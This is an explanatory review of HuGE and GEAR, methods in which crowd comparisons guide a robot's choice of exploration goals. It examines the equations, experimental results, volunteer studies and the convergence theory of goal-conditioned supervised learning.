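2. The agent starts from its initial position and uses its current policy to head for the breadcrumb.
3. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it acts at random for a fixed number of steps. It repeats the journey several times for each breadcrumb.
4. The system removes redundant states from each path, stores the path and relabels it in hindsight.
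5. The policy trains on the relabelled paths by supervised learning.
6. If people have answered new comparisons, the goal selector trains on them.

The timing of the stop in the third step affects what the policy learns. If the gripper sat at the breadcrumb for 30 timesteps, the stored path would contain 30 examples of staying still, and the policy would learn to get stuck there. When the state consists of positions, the system can detect a stuck agent by measuring how far it has moved. For camera images, Torne and colleagues trained another network to predict whether the agent could get from the state in one image to the state in another within a few timesteps.

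### Why people's answers stay out of the policy

Relabelling turns each path into a large number of training examples. Every state on the path can serve as the goal for every state before it, so a path of 100 steps gives about 5,000 examples. Training then maximises

J = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the agent took there, and g′ is a state it reached later on the same path. The policy π gives the probability of each action. If it currently gives the recorded action a probability of 0.2, training raises that number. All three inputs come from the recording of what the agent did, so the formula contains neither people's answers nor the goal selector's estimates.

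Suppose the crowd prefers a gripper on the hinge side of the cabinet. The goal selector will send the agent to the hinge far too often, and the policy will learn how to get there. But those paths are correctly labeled in the recordings as ways to reach the hinge, so training doesn't reward the policy for stopping there when its goal is an open cabinet.

People's answers still affect which paths the agent records. Until exploration produces a path that ends with the door open, the policy has no example of opening it to learn from. Supervised learning also trains the policy to copy whatever the agent did, so the policy will learn a roundabout route unless the data contains better ones.

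This separation is possible because success in HuGE is a state the agent can reach. No single state defines a backflip, because the robot may finish in the position it started from. For such tasks, relabelling the final state would not teach the behaviour people want, and a learned reward over clips is easier to apply.

### How the goal selector chooses

The goal selector gives each state s an estimated distance f(s, g) from the goal g, where smaller means closer. These are not real distances in metres or steps. The selector learns them from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, using minus signs because people prefer the smaller distance:

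P(A judged closer than B) = exp(−f(A, g)) / (exp(−f(A, g)) + exp(−f(B, g)))

Equation 1 in Torne and colleagues' paper leaves out the minus signs. As printed, it trains the selector to give larger values to the states that people prefer. But in the text below it, closer states have smaller values, and the rule for choosing a breadcrumb depends on this. If the selector had learned a value of 2 for the preferred state and 1 for the other, the rule would choose the wrong state 73% of the time (with α, a setting explained below, at 1).

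The error is probably only in the notation, since an agent that kept returning to the states people had rejected would be unlikely to learn the tasks. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) use the consistent signs in GEAR, their version of HuGE for robots that train without resets, but the printed formula mistakenly omits a logarithm in its second half.

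To choose a breadcrumb b, HuGE draws at random from the visited states with probability

p(b) = exp(−αf(b, g)) / Σ exp(−αf(s, g))

where the sum runs over all visited states. The setting α controls how closely the draw follows the selector's estimates. The table shows the probabilities for three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4.

| Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
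| 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.00012 |

When α is 0, people's answers have no effect and the agent returns to every state equally often. When there are two states and α is 1, the rule picks each state exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts a person would prefer it. Higher values of α concentrate exploration on the states that look best.

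Suppose people have misjudged the third state. The gripper is lined up with the handle, so this is the best place to explore from, but the selector has given it a distance of 4. The agent still returns there about once in 28 tries when α is 1, but only about once in 8,500 when α is 3. Torne and colleagues chose a random draw so that the agent would still sometimes return to misjudged states, and they accept that it slows exploration when the estimates are right.

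The odds can get much worse as the agent stores more states. If it has stored 1,000 different states around the hinge, each with an estimated distance of 1, then at α = 1 it returns to the misjudged state only about once in 20,000 tries. Every trip to the hinge can add more such states. A suitable α therefore depends on how many states are in the sum as well as on how often people are wrong.

### Late and missing answers

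The loop can continue even if no one answers. In experiments with people, Torne and colleagues requested 20 comparisons after every 50 attempts. If an annotator gave no answer within 30 seconds, the system skipped that batch and resumed training. The policy always has relabelled paths to learn from, and the selector can keep using its most recent estimates.

The selector also estimates distances for states that nobody has compared. If people have consistently preferred the gripper closer to the handle, the selector may assign a low distance to a new state that is closer still. Exploration can then advance even when nobody is online to give feedback. In DDL, the agent would instead keep returning to the last state somebody picked. The selector's estimates for new states can be wrong, especially beyond an obstacle that is not yet in its training data.

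Late answers are still useful because people are judging which of two states is closer to the goal, and that judgment usually still holds after the policy has changed. The main drawback of a delay is that the agent explores with an outdated selector until the answers arrive.

### Starting from demonstrations

Training from scratch can take too long on a physical robot, so HuGE can also start from a few demonstrations. The policy first learns to copy them by behaviour cloning. The demonstrations can also train the goal selector before anyone answers a comparison, because a person doing the task usually gets closer to the goal over time. The system treats each later state as preferable to each earlier one, so a demonstration with n steps provides n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. Five demonstrations of 100 steps each would provide about 25,000.

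These comparisons are not always correct. If a demonstrator moves the gripper close to the handle, drifts to the hinge by mistake and then comes back, the system will mark some hinge states as closer to the goal than the earlier state near the handle. Such errors in the selector only misdirect exploration, but human mistakes can also enter the policy, which copies the demonstrated movements directly. Later training on the agent's own paths can correct the policy's mistakes, and Torne and colleagues deliberately used imperfect demonstrations in their robot experiments.

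### Other ways to guide exploration

GEAR keeps HuGE's basic design and adds a check that the agent can reach a breadcrumb from its current position. Other researchers have used preferences to guide exploration, but they also used them in training the policy.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, describe preferences as guidance and avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, LOPE, keeps the eight best paths seen so far. An annotator compares each new path with all eight, so 20 new paths would require 160 comparisons, although the number of new paths falls as training goes on. LOPE then updates the policy in two steps. The first step raises the sparse reward that comes with the task. The second moves the policy towards the preferred paths by reducing a distance between the states that two paths visit:

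distance = similarity within path A + similarity within path B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If both paths visit the same states equally often, the distance is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the second step is equivalent to training on a shaped reward calculated from the preferred paths, so the preferences become part of what the policy optimises. If annotators consistently choose paths that end at the hinge, LOPE trains the policy to visit the hinge. The sparse reward can't counteract this until the agent has found the goal.

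LOPE worked well when the preferences were good. In one test, the agent had to collect a key, open a door and find a treasure on a 26-by-36 grid, with a reward only for the treasure. The agent never found the treasure without the preference step, and it found the treasure but learned slowly without the sparse-reward step. In a second test, a four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then get through a maze. LOPE learned to do this, while PEBBLE, which trains on a learned reward, never received any reward from the task.

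For these tests, Wang and colleagues chose landmarks along the route, such as the key and the door, and counted paths that reached them as preferred. The preferences therefore reflected knowledge of the route that a non-expert might not have. When Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferences on the grid, LOPE did worse than it did with perfect preferences. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that following the preferred paths is better than following the current policy. An annotator who misunderstands the task could easily break that assumption. Unlike HuGE, LOPE can use preferences about how the agent moves as well as where it ends up.

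A program can also choose where to explore. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) replaces Go-Explore's hand-written rules with a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The prompt gives a short description of the environment and a numbered list of archived states. The model outputs the number of the most promising state, then chooses which actions to try from there. It also decides whether each new state is interesting enough to archive. This requires no human comparisons, and the model can use general knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors.

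Errors in these decisions have different consequences. If the model selects a poor state, the agent wastes one round of exploration. If the model repeatedly fails to select a good state, the agent may never return there, because the model outputs a single number and no rule gives every state some chance of being chosen. Rejecting a good new state does more damage, because the agent can't return to a state missing from the archive unless it happens to find it again. HuGE uses people's comparisons only to choose among stored states, so a wrong answer can make a useful state less likely to be chosen but can't delete it.

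## What did the experiments with crowd-guided exploration find?

Most of the evidence for HuGE comes from simulations in which a program made the comparisons. A crowd of 109 volunteers guided the agent in one simulated task, the kitchen, and a single annotator guided each of the two tests on a physical robot.

### Six simulated tasks

Torne and colleagues chose tasks that an agent acting at random would almost never complete. In two of them, the agent navigates through either four connected rooms or a larger maze, where an attempt can last 250 steps. In the pusher task, a robot arm pushes a puck around walls to a target. In the kitchen task, the agent must open three doors in order. In block stacking, an arm with a suction gripper stacks three coloured blocks in the right order, and in Bandu it builds a castle-like structure from four pieces. An attempt at either building task lasts only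 10 or 12 steps, but at each step the agent can grasp or drop a piece anywhere on the table.

For each task, the researchers wrote a simple formula for the distance to the goal, and a synthetic labeller used it to answer the comparisons. They ran each method four times with different random seeds. The table shows the average distance left at the end of training, according to the same formula. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

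| Task | HuGE | Learned reward | PPO with dense reward | DDL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 8.54 | 2.25 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.28 | 11.38 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.91 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.63 | 4.21 |

In the table, "learned reward" refers to Christiano and colleagues' method, and behaviour cloning was trained to copy five demonstrations. HuGE finished closest to the goal on every task except the maze. Its lead was clearest on the two building tasks, where the other three reinforcement learning methods in the table made almost no progress.

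The learned reward's results in the kitchen varied widely between runs. Its average of 3.43 has a standard deviation of 4.37, which is about what you would get if three runs ended near 1 and the fourth ended between 10 and 11. Most of its runs may therefore have done nearly as well as HuGE, whose standard deviation was only 0.21. In that case, HuGE's advantage in the kitchen was mainly that it was more reliable.

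Small differences in the table mean little. Torne and colleagues also ran an "oracle" version of HuGE, which used exact distances instead of the goal selector's estimates and which they describe as an upper bound on performance. Yet ordinary HuGE finished closer to the goal than the oracle in the kitchen (0.67 against 1.06) and in Bandu (0.36 against 1.00), presumably by chance.

### Untuned rewards and other weak comparisons

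PPO's dense reward was the same untuned formula that the synthetic labeller used. Torne and colleagues conclude from HuGE's better results that HuGE is more robust to a simple reward than PPO. The pusher results are consistent with this. All four dense-reward runs ended at almost exactly 0.27, as they would if the agent kept pushing the puck towards the target and got stuck against the same wall. The formula is less risky for HuGE, which uses it only to guide exploration.

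In the maze, PPO trained with the navigation formula as its reward finished 0.0 from the goal, and HuGE finished 0.8 away. Both are close compared with PPO trained on a sparse reward, which finished 30.4 away. The formula probably explains PPO's success. Torne and colleagues call it a "shaped distance", and in the four rooms its value changes abruptly from one side of a wall to the other, so it seems to measure the route around the walls. An agent that follows such a reward has no local maximum to get stuck at, so there is no reason to expect HuGE to beat PPO here.

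The experiments also show little about how much the comparisons contribute. HuGE differs from hindsight relabelling (GCSL) in two ways: it returns to promising states before exploring, and it uses comparisons to choose those states. GCSL finished 11.72 from the goal in the kitchen and 12.87 in Bandu, so the two changes together helped a great deal. Separating their effects requires an agent that returns to states chosen for novelty alone. Torne and colleagues tested such an agent only in the four rooms, where it finished 0.13 from the goal, against 0.02 for HuGE. On the other five tasks, some of HuGE's advantage over GCSL may come just from returning to a state before exploring.

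The methods also used different neural networks. HuGE's policy had four layers of 300 to 600 units, while the policy trained on the learned reward had two layers of 256 and 64 units, and DDL's had two layers of 256. The smaller networks may have limited those two methods, but network size can't be the whole explanation, because PPO with the dense reward used the same layer sizes as HuGE and still failed at both building tasks.

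Starting HuGE from the five demonstrations greatly reduced the number of steps it needed to succeed, but didn't always improve the final result. In Bandu, HuGE did worse with demonstrations (1.87) than without them (0.36). The published results for the kitchen and the maze with demonstrations are identical (0.87, with a standard deviation of 1.02), so at least one is probably a copying error.

### How many answers HuGE needs

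Torne and colleagues used the four rooms to study how the amount and timing of feedback affect learning. They varied how often the system asked for labels, from after every attempt to after every 500. Asking more often reduced the number of steps the agent needed but increased the total number of labels. They suggest asking less often in simulation, where attempts are easy to run, and more often on a physical robot, where attempts are usually the limiting factor.

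They also varied the number of comparisons in each batch. Batches of five worked about as well as batches of 20 or 100, but the agent learned much more slowly with only one comparison per batch. The experiments with people used batches of 20, so those people may have answered more questions than the agent needed.

Another test measured the benefit of learning a goal selector by comparing HuGE with a version in which the agent returned directly to the state the labeller had picked, as in DDL. With the selector, HuGE needed 40% fewer labels when the system asked for labels after every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when it asked after every 500. The 59% figure is shaky because three of the four runs without the selector failed at that frequency. Two of the four also failed when the system asked after every 100 attempts. These failures are better evidence for the selector than the 59% figure.

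The agent could also finish learning after the labels stopped. Torne and colleagues froze the selector at different points on the route, and the agent still learned to reach the last room, though earlier freezing made it slower. It found a successful policy fairly quickly even when the selector was frozen in the second of the four rooms. They attribute this to the selector's ability to extrapolate, along with random exploration and the small chance of choosing the final goal.

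People often can't tell which of two similar states is better, so the researchers also tried a labeller that answered only when the states' distances to the goal differed by a minimum amount. With a minimum of 0.5, roughly the distance between the centres of neighbouring rooms, the labeller could do little more than identify which room was closer. The agent still learned, but much more slowly. When the researchers instead added random noise to the labeller's distances, the agent reached the goal at every noise level they tried, but needed more steps as the noise increased.

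All of these results come from the simplest of the six environments. The state is a position on a flat map, so a selector that has learned "further along this route is better" can extrapolate easily. In a kitchen with three doors, the selector can be wrong in more ways, and five comparisons per batch might not be enough.

### The volunteers in the simulated kitchen

In the crowd study, 109 people supplied 2,678 labels, about 25 each, while an agent learned the kitchen task. The whole crowd spent less than four hours on the work. The agent they guided learned better than one guided by synthetic labels. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the simple formula used to generate the synthetic labels. This is plausible, since the formula crudely mixed metres and radians, but it means the crowd was compared with weak synthetic labels. A carefully tuned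 formula might have provided better ones.

The crowd also did better than a group of four annotators who supplied 1,670 labels. The researchers conclude from this that a wider variety of feedback does no harm. The comparison supports that claim, but it can't show that variety helps, because the crowd also supplied 60% more labels. The researchers don't report how many times they repeated the crowd experiment, so the difference could also be due to luck in a single run.

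In smaller experiments with fewer annotators, HuGE also learned from 660 human labels in the four rooms task and 2,780 in the pusher task. The maze, block stacking and Bandu experiments used only synthetic labels.

Torne and colleagues describe the volunteers as "arbitrarily selected", but according to their appendix, they recruited acquaintances of collaborators. Participants lived in 13 countries on three continents, though 72% were in the United States or Spain, and five countries had only one participant each. Almost half were aged 18 to 24. At most 73% had a college or graduate degree; the education figures add up to 109%, so some people seem to have chosen more than one answer. The demographic survey covered participants' education but not their field, and some acquaintances of robotics researchers may well know the subject.

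This group probably differs from an ordinary online crowd in motivation as well as education. They were unpaid and probably took part as a favour to someone they knew, so they had little reason to rush through the questions. Paid strangers might be more careless, and the study can't show how well HuGE would work with them. It does show that untrained people with clear instructions can guide the agent, but the researchers didn't measure how often the volunteers were wrong, so we don't know how many mistakes the agent tolerated.

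### Socks and the letter U

The physical tests used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. According to the HuGE paper, one annotator supplied all the labels for each robot task, and the 109 volunteers from 13 countries worked only on the simulated kitchen. On their project page, Torne and colleagues also present the crowd's results as learning curves for the kitchen, separately from the robot experiments. MIT News mistakenly reported, in its article on HuGE and in a photo caption, that the researchers crowdsourced the data for the robot tests from the 109 volunteers. The paper may have contributed to the confusion, since the caption of its first figure describes feedback from multiple non-experts training robots in the real world.

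In one task, the robot had to pick up socks and put them in the right places. It used a 64-by-64-pixel image of the scene to choose where to grasp or release. In the other task, it drew the letter U on an erasable board.

| | Socks | Letter U |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1 | 1 |
| Labels during training | About 130 | 150 |
| Demonstrations | 5 | 5 |
| Training time | 20 or 30 hours | 6 hours |

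The paper's main text gives the training time for the socks as 20 hours, while the appendix gives about 30. Either way, the annotator answered only four to seven questions per hour on average.

Drawing the letter U was hard to learn by exploring. The robot chose among five actions at each of 12 steps, which allows about 244 million sequences, and only one was correct. The robot couldn't remove a wrong mark during an attempt, so the rest of the path was of little use as a training example. The researchers had the robot explore only a few steps at a time and gradually extend how far into the sequence it explored. Two people scored the drawings from 0 to 10 because the researchers had no formula for a good U.

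Both policies improved during training. The five demonstrations gave the robot a considerable head start. MIT News reported that HuGE learned faster than other methods in real-world experiments, but Torne and colleagues did not run any other method on the robot. The tests show that HuGE can work on hardware with very few labels. It is unclear how much of the improvement required human guidance, since the robot might have improved on its demonstrations through self-supervised practice alone.

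These tests also needed a way to restore the scene after every attempt. A mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners, and the arm followed a script to wipe the board. Many household tasks have no such reset, so a person would have to put things back each time.

### Training without resets

Balsells and colleagues designed GEAR to remove most of that work, and presented it at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. The robot alternates between two goals. For example, after pushing a bowl to the target corner, it tries to push the bowl back to where it started. Both attempts provide training data for the same policy.

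Without resets, HuGE's way of choosing a breadcrumb can fail. Suppose the bowl is stuck in the left corner and people have rated a state with the bowl far to the right as the most promising. HuGE may send the robot to that state because the robot has reached it before, but only from the normal starting position. The robot hasn't practiced getting the bowl out of the left corner, so the bowl may stay stuck.

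Balsells and colleagues therefore check whether the robot can reach a state from its current position. They fit a density model p(s, g), which estimates how common it is in the training data for a path to lead from state s to state g. The policy trains on the same paths, so it should know how to make the trips that are common in the data. GEAR then chooses an intermediate goal, or subgoal, as follows:

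1. It takes a sample of the states visited so far.
2. It discards every state g for which p(s, g) is below a threshold ε, where s is the current state.
3. It draws one of the remaining states at random, favouring those that people's comparisons place closer to the current goal, as in HuGE.
4. If no states remain, the robot explores at random.

The threshold has to suit the task. If it is too low, unreachable states get through, and if it is too high, the filter removes the newly discovered states from which the robot could make progress. In the four rooms, a threshold of 5 worked better than the other values tested, 1, 10 and 20. Balsells and colleagues also acknowledge that past frequency is a valid guide to reachability only in a small set of systems, those that move slowly enough to be treated as nearly still.

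GEAR was tested in simulation on the four rooms, a puck-pushing task, a robot navigating a furnished home, and an arm that had to open and close a microwave. A synthetic labeller answered the comparisons, and each result is an average of four runs. GEAR learned all four tasks, and more efficiently than HuGE, two methods designed for training without resets, and a method that used a learned reward. One of the two methods designed for training without resets, VICE, takes its reward from a classifier that learns to recognise the goal. The other uses hand-written dense rewards for the outward and return trips.

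Balsells and colleagues attribute GEAR's advantage over HuGE to the reachability check. In the pusher task, GEAR reached a much higher share of its subgoals than HuGE did, even though it allowed only five steps for each and HuGE had a whole episode. This is partly by design, because GEAR discards states that are hard to reach. GEAR also updates its subgoal during an episode, while HuGE keeps the same one throughout. Some of GEAR's advantage may come from these more frequent updates, since its performance fell when the interval between them was too short or too long. HuGE was also at a disadvantage here because it was built for training with resets.

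### Paid workers and physical robots

GEAR's human study used paid strangers, so it tests an ordinary crowd better than the kitchen study does. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned $0.50 for answering 12 questions, which took about two minutes. For reliability, Balsells and colleagues accepted only workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. Four of the 12 questions were about a control task with known answers, and workers were allowed at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on these. Of the 78 workers, 12 did not meet the requirements.

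This screening removes only some careless workers, because someone who guessed on all four control questions would still pass about 31% of the time.

The researchers compared four sources of feedback in the simulated four rooms:

| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Mostly computer science and robotics experts, from a university mailing list | 29 | 752 |
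| One non-expert acquaintance | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

GEAR learned successful policies from all four sources, and Balsells and colleagues report no loss of performance with non-experts. The workers' labels cost only $33 before any fees, for 66 payments of $0.50. But judging which of two points on a map is closer to a goal requires almost no robotics knowledge, so experts had little chance to show an advantage. A task in which progress is harder to see would better test whether expertise matters.

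Mechanical Turk workers also guided two physical robots. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to cross a cluttered living space with 453 labels from 40 people in eight hours. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of an enclosed area with 200 labels from 22 people in one hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations, twice as many as in the HuGE tests. Both improved during training, so these experiments, unlike HuGE's, show a crowd of non-experts helping to train physical robots.

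Two of the tasks needed more than occasional feedback from the crowd. The bowl task used more than three labels a minute and the TurtleBot task almost one a minute, compared with four to seven an hour in the sock task. About once every 30 minutes, somebody also had to nudge the bowl free when it got stuck in a corner.

GEAR still required expert work, although nobody had to write a reward function. It learned from positions instead of raw images, so the researchers had to set up cameras that tracked the robot and the bowl by colour. They note that this tracking system needed considerable tuning.

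### Replications and later comparisons

No independent replication of HuGE seems to have appeared by October 2026. The later GEAR paper compares its method with HuGE, but all six GEAR authors also worked on HuGE. The published results therefore come from one group of collaborators, who wrote the labelling formulas, chose the tasks and set up the competing methods.

Some related work supports parts of the approach. MENTOR, a method from Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), uses human feedback to choose subgoals and adds a distance constraint so that they suit the agent's current abilities. GEAR's reachability check is based on a similar idea, that a state can look promising to people and still be a poor choice for the agent.

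*SPEAR* (2026) replaces the people with a vision-language model. Early in training, a temporary reward based on the model's guidance draws a simulated robot towards relevant parts of the scene. A separate mechanism keeps the robot's behaviour varied. The final success rate was 25.6% with neither, 67.0% with the temporary reward alone, 73.6% with varied exploration alone, and 88.3% with both. These results suggest that direction and variety each help, which fits HuGE's combination of guided choices and random exploration. However, the robot in *SPEAR* is trained to maximise its guidance for a while, unlike in HuGE.

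Recent studies with real non-experts remain small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 comparisons for a simulated robot that had to open a window. The method adds a learned reward to a simple hand-written one, and it reached higher success rates than PEBBLE, which learns its whole reward from preferences. However, the interface displayed each clip's total reward above the animation as a "soft reference". The volunteers could have just picked the clip with the higher reward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well they would have judged without it.

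*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to choose the questions, a problem that HuGE leaves open. Its method estimates how reliable each trainer is and asks for feedback only on actions the agent is very uncertain about. This could reduce wasted comparisons, but the evaluation used simulated feedback instead of a real crowd.

Other researchers doubt that annotators should be asked to choose between two options. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes such choices as ambiguous and noisy in practice, and proposes a method that learns from freeform preferences instead. Balsells and colleagues also list the limited information in a comparison as a weakness of GEAR. An annotator who sees the gripper on the wrong side of a door can reject that picture, but has no way to explain what is wrong with it.

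## Does the agent still reach the goal when the feedback is wrong?

Torne and colleagues claim that when HuGE's feedback is wrong or missing, exploration suffers but policy learning is still "convergent to the optimal solution". They argue for this and test it in a four-rooms environment, but they don't prove it. The claim holds only if the agent keeps returning to every useful state, copying relabelled paths produces the best policy, and the designer has specified the right goal.

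### How long "eventually" can be

HuGE's random draw gives every stored state a probability above zero. If that probability stayed above some fixed level, the agent would be certain to choose each state eventually. In practice, this probability falls as the agent stores more states.

In the earlier example, people wrongly rated the good state, where the gripper is lined up with the handle, below the states around the hinge. With α at 1, the agent is about 20 times as likely to draw each hinge state as the good one. It begins with one state of each kind and stores another hinge state after every draw, so the chance of choosing the good state on draw k is about 0.05/k. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent will eventually choose the good state with probability 1. But it needs about 650,000 draws for a 50% chance of choosing it, and about 7 × 10¹⁹ draws for a 90% chance.

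A limited memory removes even this guarantee. Torne and colleagues list a buffer size of 1,000 for the agent's recorded attempts. If a memory of 1,000 states dropped the oldest first, the good state in this example would have only a 31% chance of being selected before it was dropped. After that, the agent could return to it only if it found it again by accident.

After the good state is chosen, the policy still has to reach it, and the random moves that follow have to lead somewhere useful. With 1,000 hinge states in memory, the good state is chosen about once in 20,000 attempts. If the policy then reaches it half the time, and the random moves grasp the handle once in 100 tries, all three happen together once in 4 million attempts. At one minute per attempt, a physical robot would need more than seven years on average.

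Feedback this bad is worse than none, since the agent would choose the good state about 20 times as often with α at 0. A designer could limit the damage by having the agent pick a stored state uniformly at random on, say, one attempt in ten, instead of using the selector. With 1,000 states, each would come up on average at least once every 10,000 attempts. Without this safeguard, the misjudged state would come up about once every 8 million attempts when α is 3.

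### When copying relabelled paths works

HuGE uses GCSL to learn its policy, so it depends on the theory behind that algorithm. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* proves that copying relabelled paths leads to the best policy if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and if the policy that collects the data has some chance of taking every action in every state. In a deterministic environment, a sequence of moves that once opened the cabinet will open it again from the same starting state.

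*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof for environments with a finite number of states. With unlimited data and a starting policy that tries every action, one round of copying is enough to produce an optimal policy. The proof leaves out errors from neural networks and limited data.

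The GCSL theorem allows for imperfect copying. If the learned policy's action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by less than ε everywhere, its chance of success is within εT of the best possible, where T is the number of steps. An attempt in HuGE's kitchen lasts 100 steps, so an error of 1% per step could lower the chance of success by as much as 100 percentage points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require an error below 0.1%. These are worst cases, and a real policy may do much better.

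A second theorem also covers environments with randomness. It gives a lower limit on the true probability of success, but subtracts a penalty of 4T(T − 1)d², where T is the number of steps per attempt and d is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With the 50-step attempts used in the GCSL experiments, a difference of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.98. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this limit is useful only when the policy has almost stopped changing.

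### Roundabout paths

The best policy need not be fast, because only the end of the episode counts. A 90-step detour is as good as a 10-step route if both end at the goal. The GCSL researchers consider this an advantage because it favours a safe long route over a risky short one. They acknowledge that their method could in theory learn roundabout paths, but in their tests it learned fairly direct ones.

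The theory also assumes that the policy receives the number of steps remaining. HuGE's policy receives only the state and the goal, so it may reach the goal late or never, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the gripper is one move from the handle, and in every recorded path it moved away and came back twice before moving onto the handle. Two-thirds of the recorded moves from that position lead away. A policy that always picks the most common move will go back and forth forever. A policy that picks moves in the recorded proportions will eventually reach the handle, but about 13% of the time it will move away at least five times first.

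A countdown would fix this, because only the move onto the handle appears in the records with one step remaining. HuGE also removes redundant states before storing a path, which may help. In the GCSL experiments, a policy without a countdown performed well. Adding one sped up learning in a spacecraft-landing game but made exploration less effective in a task where a robot arm pushed an object.

### Learning from luck

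Chance causes a deeper problem, since a bad action sometimes works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) studies a related method in which the agent aims for a total reward instead of a goal state, and one of its examples also applies to goals. Suppose a good pull opens the cabinet 99% of the time and a bad pull opens it 1% of the time, but the agent has used the good pull in only 1% of its attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the 100 good pulls open the cabinet 99 times, and the 9,900 bad pulls also open it 99 times. A policy that copies the successful attempts will choose each pull half the time and open the cabinet 50% of the time, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't help.

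If the agent had tried both pulls equally often, copying would have produced a policy that succeeds 98% of the time. How well the method handles chance therefore depends on how the agent explored, which in HuGE depends on people's answers.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a choice between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that copies attempts with a reward of 1 will take this gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that such an agent can reach a goal reliably only if success provides no information about how the chance events turned out, and they note that final states often don't meet this condition. Hidden information has the same effect as chance, so the problem may well arise for HuGE's sock-sorting robot, which saw the scene only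 as a small image.

Collecting fresh data with the updated policy doesn't always fix the problem. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes each round of training as two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour across all the goals it was pursuing, and the second favours the actions that led to each goal. The second step improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by a larger amount.

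Suppose that in the kitchen, a firm pull always opens the cabinet, while a flick opens it half the time and otherwise leaves it ajar. The agent starts with an optimal policy, using a firm pull when the goal is an open door and a flick when the goal is a door left ajar. It makes 100 attempts at each goal. The attempts at an open door provide 100 examples of firm pulls. The flicks open the door by accident 50 times, and relabelling turns these into examples of how to open it. A third of the examples for an open door are now flicks, so after copying them the agent opens the door only 83% of the time when that is the goal.

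The table shows how often the agent opens the door when that is its goal and each round of training uses only the latest attempts.

| Attempts aimed at a door left ajar | Before training | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 59% | 52% | 50% |

If people wrongly rate a door left ajar as the most promising state, HuGE will send the agent there more often, which moves it down the table. In an environment with random outcomes, policy learning depends on the feedback because the feedback changes which chance outcomes the policy copies, although Torne and colleagues write that it does not depend on the feedback at all. Keeping older attempts in the training data would slow the decline.

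In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent loses 13% of its reward in one round of training. They prove that some policies get worse with every round, and that a larger network or dataset doesn't fix this. Policies get worse when different goals lead the agent through the same states but require different actions. They propose a modified method that is guaranteed to improve the policy under certain assumptions.

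The agent could instead copy only the attempts that aimed for an open door and succeeded. If it began by using each pull half the time, the share of flicks would then fall to 33%, 20% and 11% over three rounds. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this kind of imitation as a widely used heuristic, including in systems that train language models on their own reasoning when it leads to correct answers. But in a hard task the agent has no successes to copy at first, which is why HuGE relabels failed attempts.

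Štrupl and colleagues prove that the method gets close to the best result when the environment is close enough to deterministic. This condition probably fits HuGE's simulated tasks better than a robot whose grip sometimes slips. But they also found random environments in which a tiny change in the probabilities made the agent's success rate change abruptly.

### Paths the agent cannot join

Suppose one attempt takes the gripper from its starting position to the microwave, and another takes it from the microwave to an open cabinet. Other reinforcement learning methods can combine the two by estimating the value of being at the microwave. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that copying whole paths can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. In one of their deterministic examples, an agent needs roughly 10 billion attempts to learn a 20-step task because the only kind of path worth copying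 is so rare.

HuGE partly avoids this problem because it stores the journey to a breadcrumb and the exploration beyond it as one path. This works only if the policy can get back to the breadcrumb. Balsells and colleagues removed the resets in GEAR, so attempts can start almost anywhere, which may make it harder to collect a complete route from the initial position.

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) compared copying with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Both used relabelled goals, and Q-learning did better. Simply combining the two made performance worse. Copying helped only when the researchers limited it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, according to the Q-learning estimates. A method like HuGE could use such a filter and still keep people's answers out of policy training.

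### If the goal is wrong

HuGE assumes that the designer can supply the goal. In the kitchen task, the researchers set the target position of each door, and the volunteers judged which picture was closer to it. If the designer entered the wrong position for the hinged cabinet, the final policy would aim for that position even if all 109 volunteers noticed the mistake and chose the pictures closer to the correct position.

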